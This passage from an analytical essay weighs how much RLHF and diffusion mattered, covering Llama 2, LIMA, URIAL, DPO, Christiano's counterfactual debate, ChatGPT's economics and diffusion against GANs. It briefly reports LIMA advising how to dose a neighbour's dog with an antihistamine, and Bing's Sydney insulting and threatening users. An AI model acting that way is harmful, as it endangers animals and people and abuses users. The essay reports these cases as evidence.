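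*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) offers separate evidence from Meta's Llama 2. The base model was well calibrated on each wording of a question, whereas the chat version's answers depended more on the wording. This weakens even the claim that post-training makes models usable, since ordinary users don't try several phrasings. The chat version had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

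### Meta's claim about writing

Touvron and colleagues went further than OpenAI, proposing that RLHF fundamentally drives the superior writing ability of language models, including their ability to outperform human annotators at some tasks.

They argue that demonstrations are a weak way to train a model because annotators vary in how well they write, and a model that imitates them learns their bad answers along with their good ones. The model also can't easily learn to write better than the best annotators. Comparisons avoid both problems, because people can recognize better writing than they can produce. A model that varies its answers will sometimes produce one better than the annotators' own, and the reward model can then reinforce it.

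Meta followed this reasoning with Llama 2-Chat, stopping at 27,540 written demonstrations and collecting over 1.4 million comparisons. It trained five successive RLHF versions, gathering new comparisons on the latest version each time so that the reward model stayed accurate on that version's responses. Scored by Meta's own reward models, the chat model overtook ChatGPT after the third version. With GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, the final version's win rate was above 60 percent. Human raters compared the largest Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, none involving code or reasoning. They preferred Llama 2-Chat on 36 percent, called 31.5 percent a tie, and preferred ChatGPT on the rest, which makes the two about even.

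This is good evidence that repeated rounds of feedback kept improving the model, according to its judges. It is weaker evidence for the claim about writing. The team switched to comparisons because it had examined 180 examples and found that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own. The model had reached that level by imitation, through supervised fine-tuning, before any RLHF. Touvron and colleagues also cited studies of ChatGPT as evidence that models outdo annotators, but ChatGPT had no version without RLHF to compare it with.

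Progress wasn't steady either. The third RLHF version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines, apparently because it was trained only on samples from the version just before it. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem.

It is also unclear how much of the gain needed reinforcement learning in the strict sense. Until the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling. In this method, the model generates many answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model trains on that answer as if a person had written it. Meta counts this as RLHF, and it does depend on human preferences. But in each round, rejection sampling can only select from answers the model already generates.

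The argument that people can recognize better writing than they can produce is sound, and it explains how a model could surpass the people who train it. But pretraining offers another explanation. A base model is trained on the work of many writers who are better than any contractor, so it may already have been able to write well, and RLHF may have made good writing the default. Both explanations predict that answers improve as comparisons accumulate. To distinguish them, someone would have to show that the base model couldn't produce equally good writing with any reasonable prompt or number of attempts, which Meta's experiments didn't try to do.

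### What newer models add

The effect of RLHF has become harder to isolate since InstructGPT. By Lambert's estimates, InstructGPT used about 10,000 instructions with answers and 100,000 comparisons, and Tülu 3 used about a million of each. *Tulu 3* (2024) also replaced PPO with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, and added a stage of RLVR after it. It released a copy of the model after every stage, so anyone can test what each stage contributed. Lambert notes that base models are also getting more flexible as developers improve the mixture of data, so a base model of 2026 probably needs less help to be usable than GPT-3 did.

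*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares two kinds of training that most chat models combine. One copy of a partly pretrained model received supervised fine-tuning and another received reinforcement learning, both to improve its mathematics. On six general tests outside mathematics, supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's scores by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. The rewards came from mathematics problems, not human preferences, so the result is stronger evidence about the way of updating a model than about RLHF as a whole. Still, it suggests that people may have blamed reinforcement learning for damage done by supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT's scores are mixed on this point, since supervised fine-tuning alone caused nearly all of the large model's loss on DROP but less than half of its loss on translation.

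Lambert's elicitation theory holds that the base model limits how well a language model can perform, and that post-training brings performance closer to that limit. He adds that simple post-training methods fall well short of the limit, so better ones can bring large gains from the same base model. GPT-4's exam results are compatible with this view, because worked examples in the prompt had already brought out much of the base model's ability.

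The evidence on ability therefore favors people who credit scale. Where questions have fixed answers and the base model gets a suitable prompt, RLHF has improved little except truthfulness, and has sometimes lowered scores by a few points. Türkoğlu (2026) similarly reports in *Large Language Models* that when Zheng and colleagues trained a model on selected conversations, GPT-4 rated it a better conversationalist, but its scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed.

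The evidence on usability supports crediting RLHF, at least for the models of 2022 and 2023. Touvron and colleagues observed that by then several public base models matched GPT-3 or Chinchilla on standard tests, but none could replace ChatGPT. Supervised fine-tuning would have closed part of that gap, but InstructGPT's labelers still preferred the RLHF model to the supervised one nearly three times out of four.

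Writing doesn't fit neatly under either heading. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on what readers think of it, but an essay that readers consistently prefer is, for most purposes, a better essay. If writing ability is judged by reader preference, RLHF trains for it directly, and Meta's claim is at least partly true by definition. If it is judged against the best a base model could write with enough prompting and attempts, the claim is still unproven.

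## Whether another method could have replaced RLHF

RLHF combines human comparisons with reinforcement learning, and a substitute could replace either or both. Since 2021, researchers have built assistants in all three ways. Most of the strongest results came after ChatGPT, though, so they are better evidence of what was possible than of what would have happened in 2022 without RLHF.

### Prompting a base model

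The cheapest substitute leaves the model's parameters alone. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, put a description of a helpful assistant and three sample questions with answers in front of every user's request, about 1,000 tokens in all, and let a base model continue the text. They call this method URIAL. GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and accuracy, and ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 harmful requests for safety. The average scores were:

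| Base model | With a bare template | With URIAL | After the developer's own tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7B | not tested | 4.63 | 4.44 (supervised only) |
| Llama 2, 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

With the largest model, URIAL's fixed prompt did slightly better than Meta's RLHF. A careful prompt had done much less for GPT-3, which still lost to InstructGPT 71 percent of the time. The two tests are only loosely comparable because they used different judges and questions. But URIAL did best on the stronger base models, so prompting probably became a better substitute for RLHF as pretraining improved, and it would have been a weaker one when OpenAI was building InstructGPT.

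Lin and colleagues also looked at what tuning had changed. They had the 7B chat version of Llama 2 write answers, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7 percent of the time and in its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The tokens at the remaining positions were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" or the start of an apology. The two models usually agreed on factual content, and they differed most at the beginning of an answer.

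This is good evidence that the knowledge came from pretraining, but weaker evidence that the change was small, because the base model was always continuing text that the chat model had begun. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three predictions, and a single such token can turn an answer into a refusal.

URIAL also borrows from models trained with RLHF. Lin and colleagues adapted its description of the assistant from Llama 2-Chat and modeled the sample answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, including their numbered lists, which they suspect came from reward models trained on human feedback. Someone could have written such a prompt in 2021, but they would have had to guess what users like, which human comparisons are one way to find out. Lin and colleagues also don't recommend URIAL for everything, since coding, mathematics and agents may still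 need tuning.

### Training on good examples

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's parameters but needs no comparisons between answers. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 prompts with good answers. They took 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote 200 themselves. They were testing their "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people.

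Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answers equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The models had different pretraining, so LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 may partly reflect a better base model.

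InstructGPT's labelers clearly preferred RLHF models to supervised fine-tuned models with the same pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning might have come closer with a smaller, better set of examples than the 13,000 OpenAI used. When Zhou and colleagues trained smaller models, using up to 16 times as many examples didn't improve the answers, but filtering the examples for quality raised scores by half a point on a six-point scale.

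LIMA needed only a few sample dialogues to get much better at conversation. Its original 1,000 examples contained none, and in test conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent.

LIMA was less reliable when users asked for something harmful. It responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to quiet a neighbor's dog by slipping something into its food, LIMA suggested an antihistamine and explained the dosing. Only 13 of its training examples dealt with such requests, so more examples might have helped. Zhou and colleagues warn that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can produce a weak answer, and that examples this good are hard to write in large numbers.

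Even LIMA made some use of human preferences. For each Stack Exchange question, the researchers took the top answer and required a score of at least 10, so the site's voters helped select the training data. But the researchers did not train a reward model or train LIMA on rejected answers.

Instruction tuning is more relevant to the history, because it predates InstructGPT. Researchers take existing datasets for tasks such as answering questions, rewrite them as instructions with known answers, and fine-tune a model on many tasks at once. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) introduced FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, which covered kinds of tasks left out of its tuning. A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) presented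 a similar model, T0. It beat models up to 16 times its size on several standard datasets, according to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023).

By late 2021, two groups had made models that followed instructions better without using preference data. But their tasks mostly had short, fixed answers, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the two groups' datasets, FLAN and T0, and their labelers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78 and 79 percent of the time, respectively. Instruction tuning could replace RLHF for many of the standard tests of the period, but it was a poor substitute for RLHF in making a general assistant.

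Later experiments have also weakened the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of one task, such as school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The task-specific examples gave much better results on those tasks. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what tuning changes is style but finds that reasoning may go deeper. If post-training can teach more than format, good prompts and a few polished answers can't replace all of it. But this doesn't favor RLHF in particular, because the task-specific training was also supervised.

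### Keeping the comparisons without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same human comparisons as RLHF but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the formula for π*, the best possible solution to the RLHF objective, and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

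Every tuned model therefore implies a reward function. Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is impractical. But the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. The loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l becomes

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

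Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The difference is then 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. Training can use a fixed file of comparisons, so the model does not need to generate new answers.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58 percent of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the results didn't prove that DPO would work as well on the largest models. Developers have since adopted it for models larger than those tested, including Tülu 3.

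DPO therefore replaces RLHF's algorithm but keeps its central idea, learning from people's choices between answers. Its derivation also begins with RLHF's objective. In the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned a model only on the answers people had preferred. Its summaries were not significantly better than before, so in that experiment the model needed to learn from the rejected answers too.

Another option is to keep reinforcement learning but replace some of the human feedback with feedback from an AI system. Anthropic trained the Claude model in the LIMA comparison partly this way, and crowd workers preferred its answers to LIMA's a little over half the time.

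### Why reinforcement learning can still do better

A 2020 experiment on summarization is the usual evidence that imitating human-written examples isn't enough. Wolfe recounts in *The Story of RLHF* that a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback beat a supervised model ten times its size. The supervised model had learned from Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. Many of these summaries were presumably hasty, so better examples might have narrowed the gap. Wolfe considers the ability to learn from human feedback one of the biggest causes of the generative AI boom.

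It is harder to explain why reinforcement learning should beat DPO, since both learn from the same comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and that the answers a model generates in training add no new human judgments. The paper proves that under ideal conditions, with reward models and language models that can represent the same functions, both methods produce the same result.

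In practice, the two methods gave different results. An experiment on summarization used the same comparisons, starting model and DPO loss for both. One method trained on the original pairs. In the other, the model wrote 25 new summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. The method with new summaries performed clearly better. It even improved a model that had already been through ordinary DPO, with no further human data.

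Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts brought almost no gain, which suggests that the extra summaries didn't help just by making the training problem easier. The advantage also persisted with a narrow dataset, which counts against the idea that the reward model benefited from more varied data. They favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn the simpler task from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then searches for summaries that the resulting reward model scores highly. They supported this by showing that a much smaller reward model could pick the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the model that wrote them.

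This resembles Meta's argument that people can recognize better writing than they can produce, but it is about networks instead of annotators. If it is right, reinforcement learning has a lasting advantage wherever answers are easier to judge than to write. However, the evidence comes from one task and fairly small models, and it concerns only how to use human comparisons after collecting them.

### Whether someone else would have built it

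None of these experiments shows how long a replacement would have taken. The fullest argument about that is in Paul Christiano's 2023 essay on the impact of RLHF research and the discussion below it. Christiano had tried RLHF on language models in mid-2017 with Alec Radford, who later led the work on GPT-2. The prototype used LSTMs and didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a team at OpenAI that finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. So the idea was available before language models were good enough to make it worthwhile.

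Christiano gives two reasons for thinking that RLHF made little difference to the pace of AI. First, he thinks imitating good examples works nearly as well, and that less elegant fixes could have dealt with many of the remaining problems. Second, he thinks someone would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. For example, John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano expects that he would have found RLHF or something equally good. Christiano thinks that in the most likely world without RLHF, simpler methods worked just as well.

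His critic in the debate, who thinks RLHF sped up commercial AI, replied that other companies had had plenty of time. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point. He wrote that among companies focused on making AI more capable, only Anthropic had set up its own RLHF system in that time, and many of its staff came from OpenAI. He also didn't count Schulman as independent evidence, because Schulman was partly motivated by safety and worked in the same organization.

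DeepMind complicates the critic's argument because it announced Sparrow, which also used RLHF, two months before ChatGPT. But DeepMind researchers had helped write the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, so they did not discover the method independently. Sparrow is evidence that RLHF would have reached the market without OpenAI's product team, but it gives little evidence of what would have happened if nobody had published the idea.

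They also disagreed about what had held back earlier chatbots. The critic thought the main obstacle was that the chatbots said offensive or embarrassing things, and that RLHF could prevent this much more easily than a collection of good examples could. Christiano thought the main obstacle was that the underlying models were far weaker. Another participant suggested that models trained with RLHF and those trained with supervised fine-tuning differ modestly in the quality of their good answers and more in how often they give bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by the bad ones. LIMA's results fit this fairly well, since it scored well on ordinary requests but had trouble with malicious ones.

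Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, soon provided a possible test case when it insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it on conversations but had not used RLHF. The critic concluded that RLHF was the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. But another commenter noted that Sydney often repeated itself, which earlier models without RLHF had not done, and suspected that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Since Gwern's account of the training was a guess, Sydney is weak evidence for either view.

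Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He estimated that ChatGPT as a whole had sped up AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16. The critic credited at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies at least 4 to 8 weeks for RLHF itself. Neither estimated how much later a good assistant would have appeared without RLHF, and that delay could have been considerably longer than the effect on AI as a whole.

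### How RLHF encouraged scaling

At OpenAI, scale and RLHF were each partly a reason for the other. Dario Amodei, who managed Christiano there and persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start, later said in a conversation with his Anthropic co-founders that "the whole reason for scaling these models up" was that RLHF needed a more intelligent model to start from.

That is probably too strong. In the same conversation Chris Olah, another founder, added that the safety team also worked on scaling because it thought forecasting AI trends would get its concerns taken seriously, and Amodei agreed. OpenAI had also expected gains from scale when it announced GPT-2, and the announcement didn't mention RLHF. The 2020 summarizer needed only 1.3 billion parameters for RLHF to work on a narrow task, although that was already close to the size of GPT-2.

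Still, the remark fits with the failed prototype of 2017, and it complicates the question of what would have happened without RLHF, because one of the reasons for building GPT-3 would have been missing. RLHF and its substitutes would have accomplished little without the larger models, since a prompt or 1,000 good examples can bring out only what a model learned in pretraining.

### ChatGPT and the money

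RLHF could also have contributed to scale through the investment that ChatGPT attracted. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models, and that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. Schulman said in the same article that standard benchmarks showed little difference in raw ability, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable.

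The public reacted as if the step were enormous. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release, and could not recall a consumer app growing faster. The critic estimated that ChatGPT brought in an extra $10 billion of investment, which would have added 2 to 5 percent to the $200 to $500 billion he estimated for all AI investment in 2023, including spending inside companies such as Google. Christiano was willing to accept that increase, and guessed that it would bring human-level AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. The critic estimated a larger speedup, mainly because he thought this money went more directly into general AI, and so counted each dollar as three to five dollars of ordinary AI investment.

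The timing also limits how much progress can be credited to the investment that ChatGPT attracted. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, so that investment can't have paid for the pretraining. Christiano argued that ChatGPT mattered because people had not noticed how good language models had become, and that GPT-4 would probably have made them notice if nothing else had. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT, so on his argument ChatGPT brought the investment forward by a few months. But GPT-4 was also trained with RLHF, so the argument is weaker for a world without RLHF than for one without ChatGPT.

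The question then is whether a chatbot tuned without RLHF would have drawn the same response. Christiano thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because of its conversational format and how easy it was to try. OpenAI's models allow a rough comparison. Text-davinci-002, available to developers from early 2022, was trained by supervised fine-tuning. Text-davinci-003 (LIMA's DaVinci003) used RLHF with PPO and came out a few days before ChatGPT. One participant in the discussion, who used these models most days, noticed a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another found 002 unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was better on the day it came out.

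OpenAI had fine-tuned even 002 on answers from its models that human reviewers rated highly. Some people count this as RLHF, while others reserve the name for reinforcement learning against a reward model. Under the broad definition, 002 is no evidence that a company could have done without RLHF. Under the narrow one, it suggests that most of the improvement developers noticed came before RLHF, although 002 also had a better base model than the original GPT-3.

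Nobody released a free, general chatbot built on GPT-3.5 without RLHF, so there is no direct comparison. LIMA makes it plausible that such a chatbot would have impressed people in its first week, because crowd workers liked the LIMA model's answers to ordinary requests and 30 example dialogues were enough to make it conversational. Keeping the chatbot open to millions of people who were trying to make it misbehave would have been harder. OpenAI could have written more examples of refusals, filtered the output or accepted more embarrassment, and any of these might have worked well enough. A delay of some months seems more likely than one of years, but that depends on what a cautious company would have tolerated, which experiments on answer quality can't tell us.

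## What diffusion changed in image generation, and what could have replaced it

Whether diffusion was necessary depends on how good the other image generation methods are. Several of them share components with diffusion despite their different names, which complicates the comparison.

### How diffusion makes a picture

To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers, scaled here to run from −1 to 1. Training starts by spoiling it. The software picks a noise level t between 1 and 1,000 and calculates

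x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The original picture is x_0, and ε is random noise drawn from a bell curve, with one value for each number in the picture. ᾱ_t determines how much of each goes into the mixture. Jonathan Ho and colleagues defined it through a thousand small steps, each adding noise with variance β. β rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over those steps, and ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β) over the first t steps. With these values, x_250 is 0.72 times the picture plus 0.69 times the noise. At step 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96. At step 1,000 they are 0.006 and almost exactly 1, so practically nothing of the picture remains.

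A neural network, written ε_θ, receives the spoiled picture and the level t, and estimates the noise. Its loss is the average squared error:

loss = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 and its noise at level 250 is −1.2. The noisy value is 0.72 × 0.5 − 0.69 × 1.2, or about −0.47. If the network predicts that the noise is −1.0, the squared error for that pixel is 0.04. The network receives only the −0.47 and the noisy pixels around it, so it can predict well only by learning what pictures tend to look like. As with next-word prediction, no one has to label the data, because the correct answer is the noise that the software added.

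To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise at level 1,000 and works down to level 1, each time calculating

x_(t−1) = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t z

It subtracts a small part of the estimated noise, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise z, whose size is σ_t. (It leaves out the fresh noise at the last step.)

Removing all the noise at once would give a blurry picture, because pure noise is compatible with every possible image and the network's best single guess is an average of them. With small steps, the program can settle the rough layout first and the details later. A step that adds only a little noise is also mathematically easier to undo, because the possible results form approximately a bell curve and the network has to supply little more than its center. Undoing a large step could lead to many quite different pictures, which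 no single bell curve describes.

### Following a caption

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) described an OpenAI diffusion model that generates images from captions. A transformer encodes the caption, and the image network's attention layers use that encoding at every denoising step. On its own, this produces images that match the caption rather loosely. Much of GLIDE's quality comes from classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022).

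For part of the training, the software replaces some captions with an empty one, 20 percent of them in GLIDE's case. The network thus learns to estimate noise both with and without a description. When generating, the program runs it both ways at each step and exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = ε_θ(x_t | no caption) + s · (ε_θ(x_t | caption) − ε_θ(x_t | no caption))

If the estimates for one pixel are 0.2 without the caption and 0.3 with it, a guidance scale s of 3 gives 0.5. This moves the picture further toward what the caption implies, but it reduces variety and roughly doubles the computation per step.

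Human judges rated the guided pictures much higher than the unguided ones. The Elo ratings that Nichol and colleagues report, on the scale used for chess players, imply that guided pictures would win about 73 percent of comparisons for realism and 78 percent for matching the caption.

They also trained a version with 300 million parameters, a twelfth as many as the main model. By the same conversion, the small model with guidance would beat the large one without it 57 percent of the time for realism and 64 percent for captions. When both use guidance, the large model wins 65 percent of the time for realism and 60 percent for captions. As in the InstructGPT result, a modest change in technique outweighed a large difference in size, though the margins here are much narrower.

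### Working on a compressed picture

Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which took a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues put the training time of the strongest ones at 150 to 1,000 days on a single GPU. Generating 50,000 pictures took about five days, or nearly nine seconds each. Much of that computation went into details too fine for anyone to notice.

To fix this, they first trained an autoencoder. One half shrinks a picture to a smaller grid of numbers, and the other half expands the grid back into a picture. Diffusion runs entirely on the small grid. If each side shrinks eightfold, the network has 64 times fewer positions to process. The autoencoder needs training only once, and other models can reuse it.

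An autoencoder trained only to match pixels produces blurry images. To prevent this, Rombach and colleagues also trained theirs against a second network that classifies patches of an image as real or generated, which is the central idea of a GAN. Stable Diffusion grew out of this work, so it relies partly on GAN-style training, which diffusion is supposed to have replaced.

### Stable training and slow sampling

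A GAN's generator learns from the feedback of a second network, the discriminator, which is trained at the same time. Each network's improvement changes the other's task, so neither has a fixed target. If the discriminator gets too far ahead, the generator learns little from it. The generator may also end up producing only a few kinds of image that reliably fool the discriminator, a failure called mode collapse.

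Ian Goodfellow, who introduced GANs in 2014, recalls in Le Random's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* that colleagues told him training one neural network was hard enough without training a second one inside the loop. He considers the objection fair and thinks this difficulty is a large part of why GANs are no longer the leading method.

Diffusion training has none of this back-and-forth, because the noise is known in advance and the right answer for a given noisy picture never changes. The loss also covers every training picture, so a network that fails to learn the unusual ones has a higher loss.

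Diffusion's disadvantage is that generating images is slow. A GAN makes a picture in one pass through its network, while the model of Ho and colleagues needs 1,000. Nichol and colleagues used fewer steps for GLIDE, but their unoptimized program still took 15 seconds per image on a data-center GPU. Comparisons of training compute leave out the compute used to generate images, which a popular service needs for every request.

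### Diffusion against the best GANs of 2021

The usual score for image generators is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. Researchers run a large set of generated pictures and a set of real ones through an image classifier called Inception, and record the features it calculates just before choosing a label. They then compare the two sets of features:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

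The μ terms are the average features of the real and generated pictures, the Σ terms describe how the features vary, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the spreads. If real pictures have an average of 5 and a spread of 2, and generated ones have an average of 5 and a spread of 1, the FID is 1. The generated pictures vary too little, even though each one might look fine. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the two sets match perfectly on this measure.

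Much of the progress in 2020 came from changing the training objective. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, Ho and colleagues got an FID of 13.51 when they trained noise prediction on the objective derived from theory. The simplified loss above brought it down to 3.17. It gives less weight to pictures with very little noise, so training focuses more on the harder cases.

Diffusion still trailed GANs on larger and more varied pictures. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, suggested two reasons. Researchers had spent years refining GAN architectures, and GANs could give up variety for quality. So the pair first improved the diffusion network, partly by borrowing components from BigGAN, a large GAN from 2018. They then invented an earlier form of guidance, in which a separate classifier pushes each step toward the wanted category. ImageNet,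 in this table, is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and the bedrooms and cats come from a collection called LSUN:

| Test | Best GAN | Diffusion without guidance | Diffusion with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms, 256 × 256 pixels | 2.35 | 1.90 | not used |
| Cats, 256 × 256 | 7.25 | 5.57 | not used |
| ImageNet, 128 × 128 | 3.36 | 5.91 | 2.97 |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 6.95 | 10.94 | 4.59 |
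| ImageNet, 512 × 512 | 8.43 | 23.24 | 7.72 |

Diffusion alone won on pictures of a single subject, but it clearly lost on ImageNet until Dhariwal and Nichol added guidance. Adding a stage that enlarges small pictures lowered the last score to 3.85. The guided models also covered more of the variety in real photographs. At 256 × 256, about 52 percent of real images fell within the range of what the diffusion model generated, compared with 28 percent for BigGAN-deep, a later version of BigGAN.

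"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" also compared models trained with similar amounts of compute, which is rare in this literature, and found that diffusion did better with the same compute or less. On cat images, a diffusion model trained for 92 GPU-days reached an FID of 5.57 (lower is better), while the GAN took 115 GPU-days to reach 7.25. On ImageNet at 256 × 256, a diffusion model reached 4.93 after 126 GPU-days. BigGAN-deep reached 6.95 after 128 to 256 GPU-days, a range based on a rough conversion from training time on Google's chips.

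The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of diffusion, because the diffusion model also used a newer network than its rivals. In one series of tests, changes to the network lowered the FID from 13.21 to 10.21 with the training method unchanged. The budgets also leave out sampling, though the gap in sampling was already closing. With only 25 steps, the guided model reached an FID of 5.44 at 256 × 256, better than BigGAN-deep.

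### DALL-E, GLIDE and DALL-E 2

With the first DALL-E, OpenAI tested whether small datasets and models had limited earlier work on text-to-image generation. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) trained an autoregressive transformer with 12 billion parameters on 250 million captioned images from the internet.

DALL-E treats a picture much as GPT-3 treats text. An autoencoder turns each picture into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, each chosen from 8,192 possibilities. A transformer then predicts the 1,024 image tokens one after another, based on the caption. For the published results, DALL-E generated 512 candidates per caption, and the best was selected using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well pictures match captions. In a comparison with a leading GAN, judges found DALL-E's picture more realistic 90 percent of the time, although only the GAN had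 trained on the dataset that supplied the test captions.

DALL-E 2 followed about 14 months later and was smaller, with a total of 5.5 billion parameters in its diffusion models, including the stages that enlarge the picture. On MS-COCO, the dataset of everyday scenes that supplied those captions, its FID was 10.39, compared with roughly 28 for DALL-E.

But OpenAI changed much more than the generator. In the DALL-E 2 paper, Ramesh and colleagues describe a system with two parts: a "prior" that turns the caption into a CLIP embedding, which is a list of numbers summarizing a picture's content, and a decoder that generates a picture from that embedding. The system also used guidance and two extra models to raise the resolution to 1,024 × 1,024. OpenAI trained the public version for longer, on a larger dataset filtered for attractive pictures.

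GLIDE, a diffusion model from December 2021, is a better test because it trained on DALL-E's dataset with roughly the same compute. It had 3.5 billion parameters, plus 1.5 billion for enlarging pictures. Judges preferred its pictures to DALL-E's 87 percent of the time for realism and 69 percent for matching the caption, even though DALL-E could generate many candidates and keep the best. Judges slightly preferred GLIDE's realism to DALL-E 2's, but DALL-E 2's pictures were more varied. DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at requests such as a red cube on top of a blue one, because the CLIP summary it works from doesn't clearly record which color belongs to which object.

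DALL-E's autoencoder loses fine detail, which blurs its pictures. When Nichol and colleagues passed GLIDE's pictures through the same autoencoder, GLIDE's win rate against DALL-E for realism fell from 87 to 66 percent. Its lead on the Bradley-Terry scale dropped from 1.90 points to 0.66, so the blur explains about two thirds of the original lead. GLIDE also used guidance, which DALL-E didn't, and guidance was worth about 0.99 points in GLIDE's own tests. If these leads simply added up, GLIDE would have lost without guidance and with DALL-E's blur.

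They probably don't simply add together, since the judges assessed guidance on sharp pictures. The autoregressive method also partly caused the blur. Predicting tokens one at a time is practical only for short sequences, and Rombach and colleagues argue that this forces such models to compress too heavily. Still, the calculation suggests that much of the improvement came from two components that an autoregressive model could also have used.

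The DALL-E 2 paper makes an even closer comparison between two versions of the prior, the component that turns a caption into a summary of the picture. One was autoregressive and the other used diffusion, and each had a billion parameters. The complete system had an FID score (lower is better) of 10.63 with the autoregressive prior and 10.39 with the diffusion prior. Judges preferred the diffusion version by a few points on every measure, and it had trained on 40 percent fewer examples. Diffusion had a modest advantage in both quality and training compute. The test covers only the prior, and both versions relied on a diffusion decoder to draw the picture.

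### Whether GANs could have done the job

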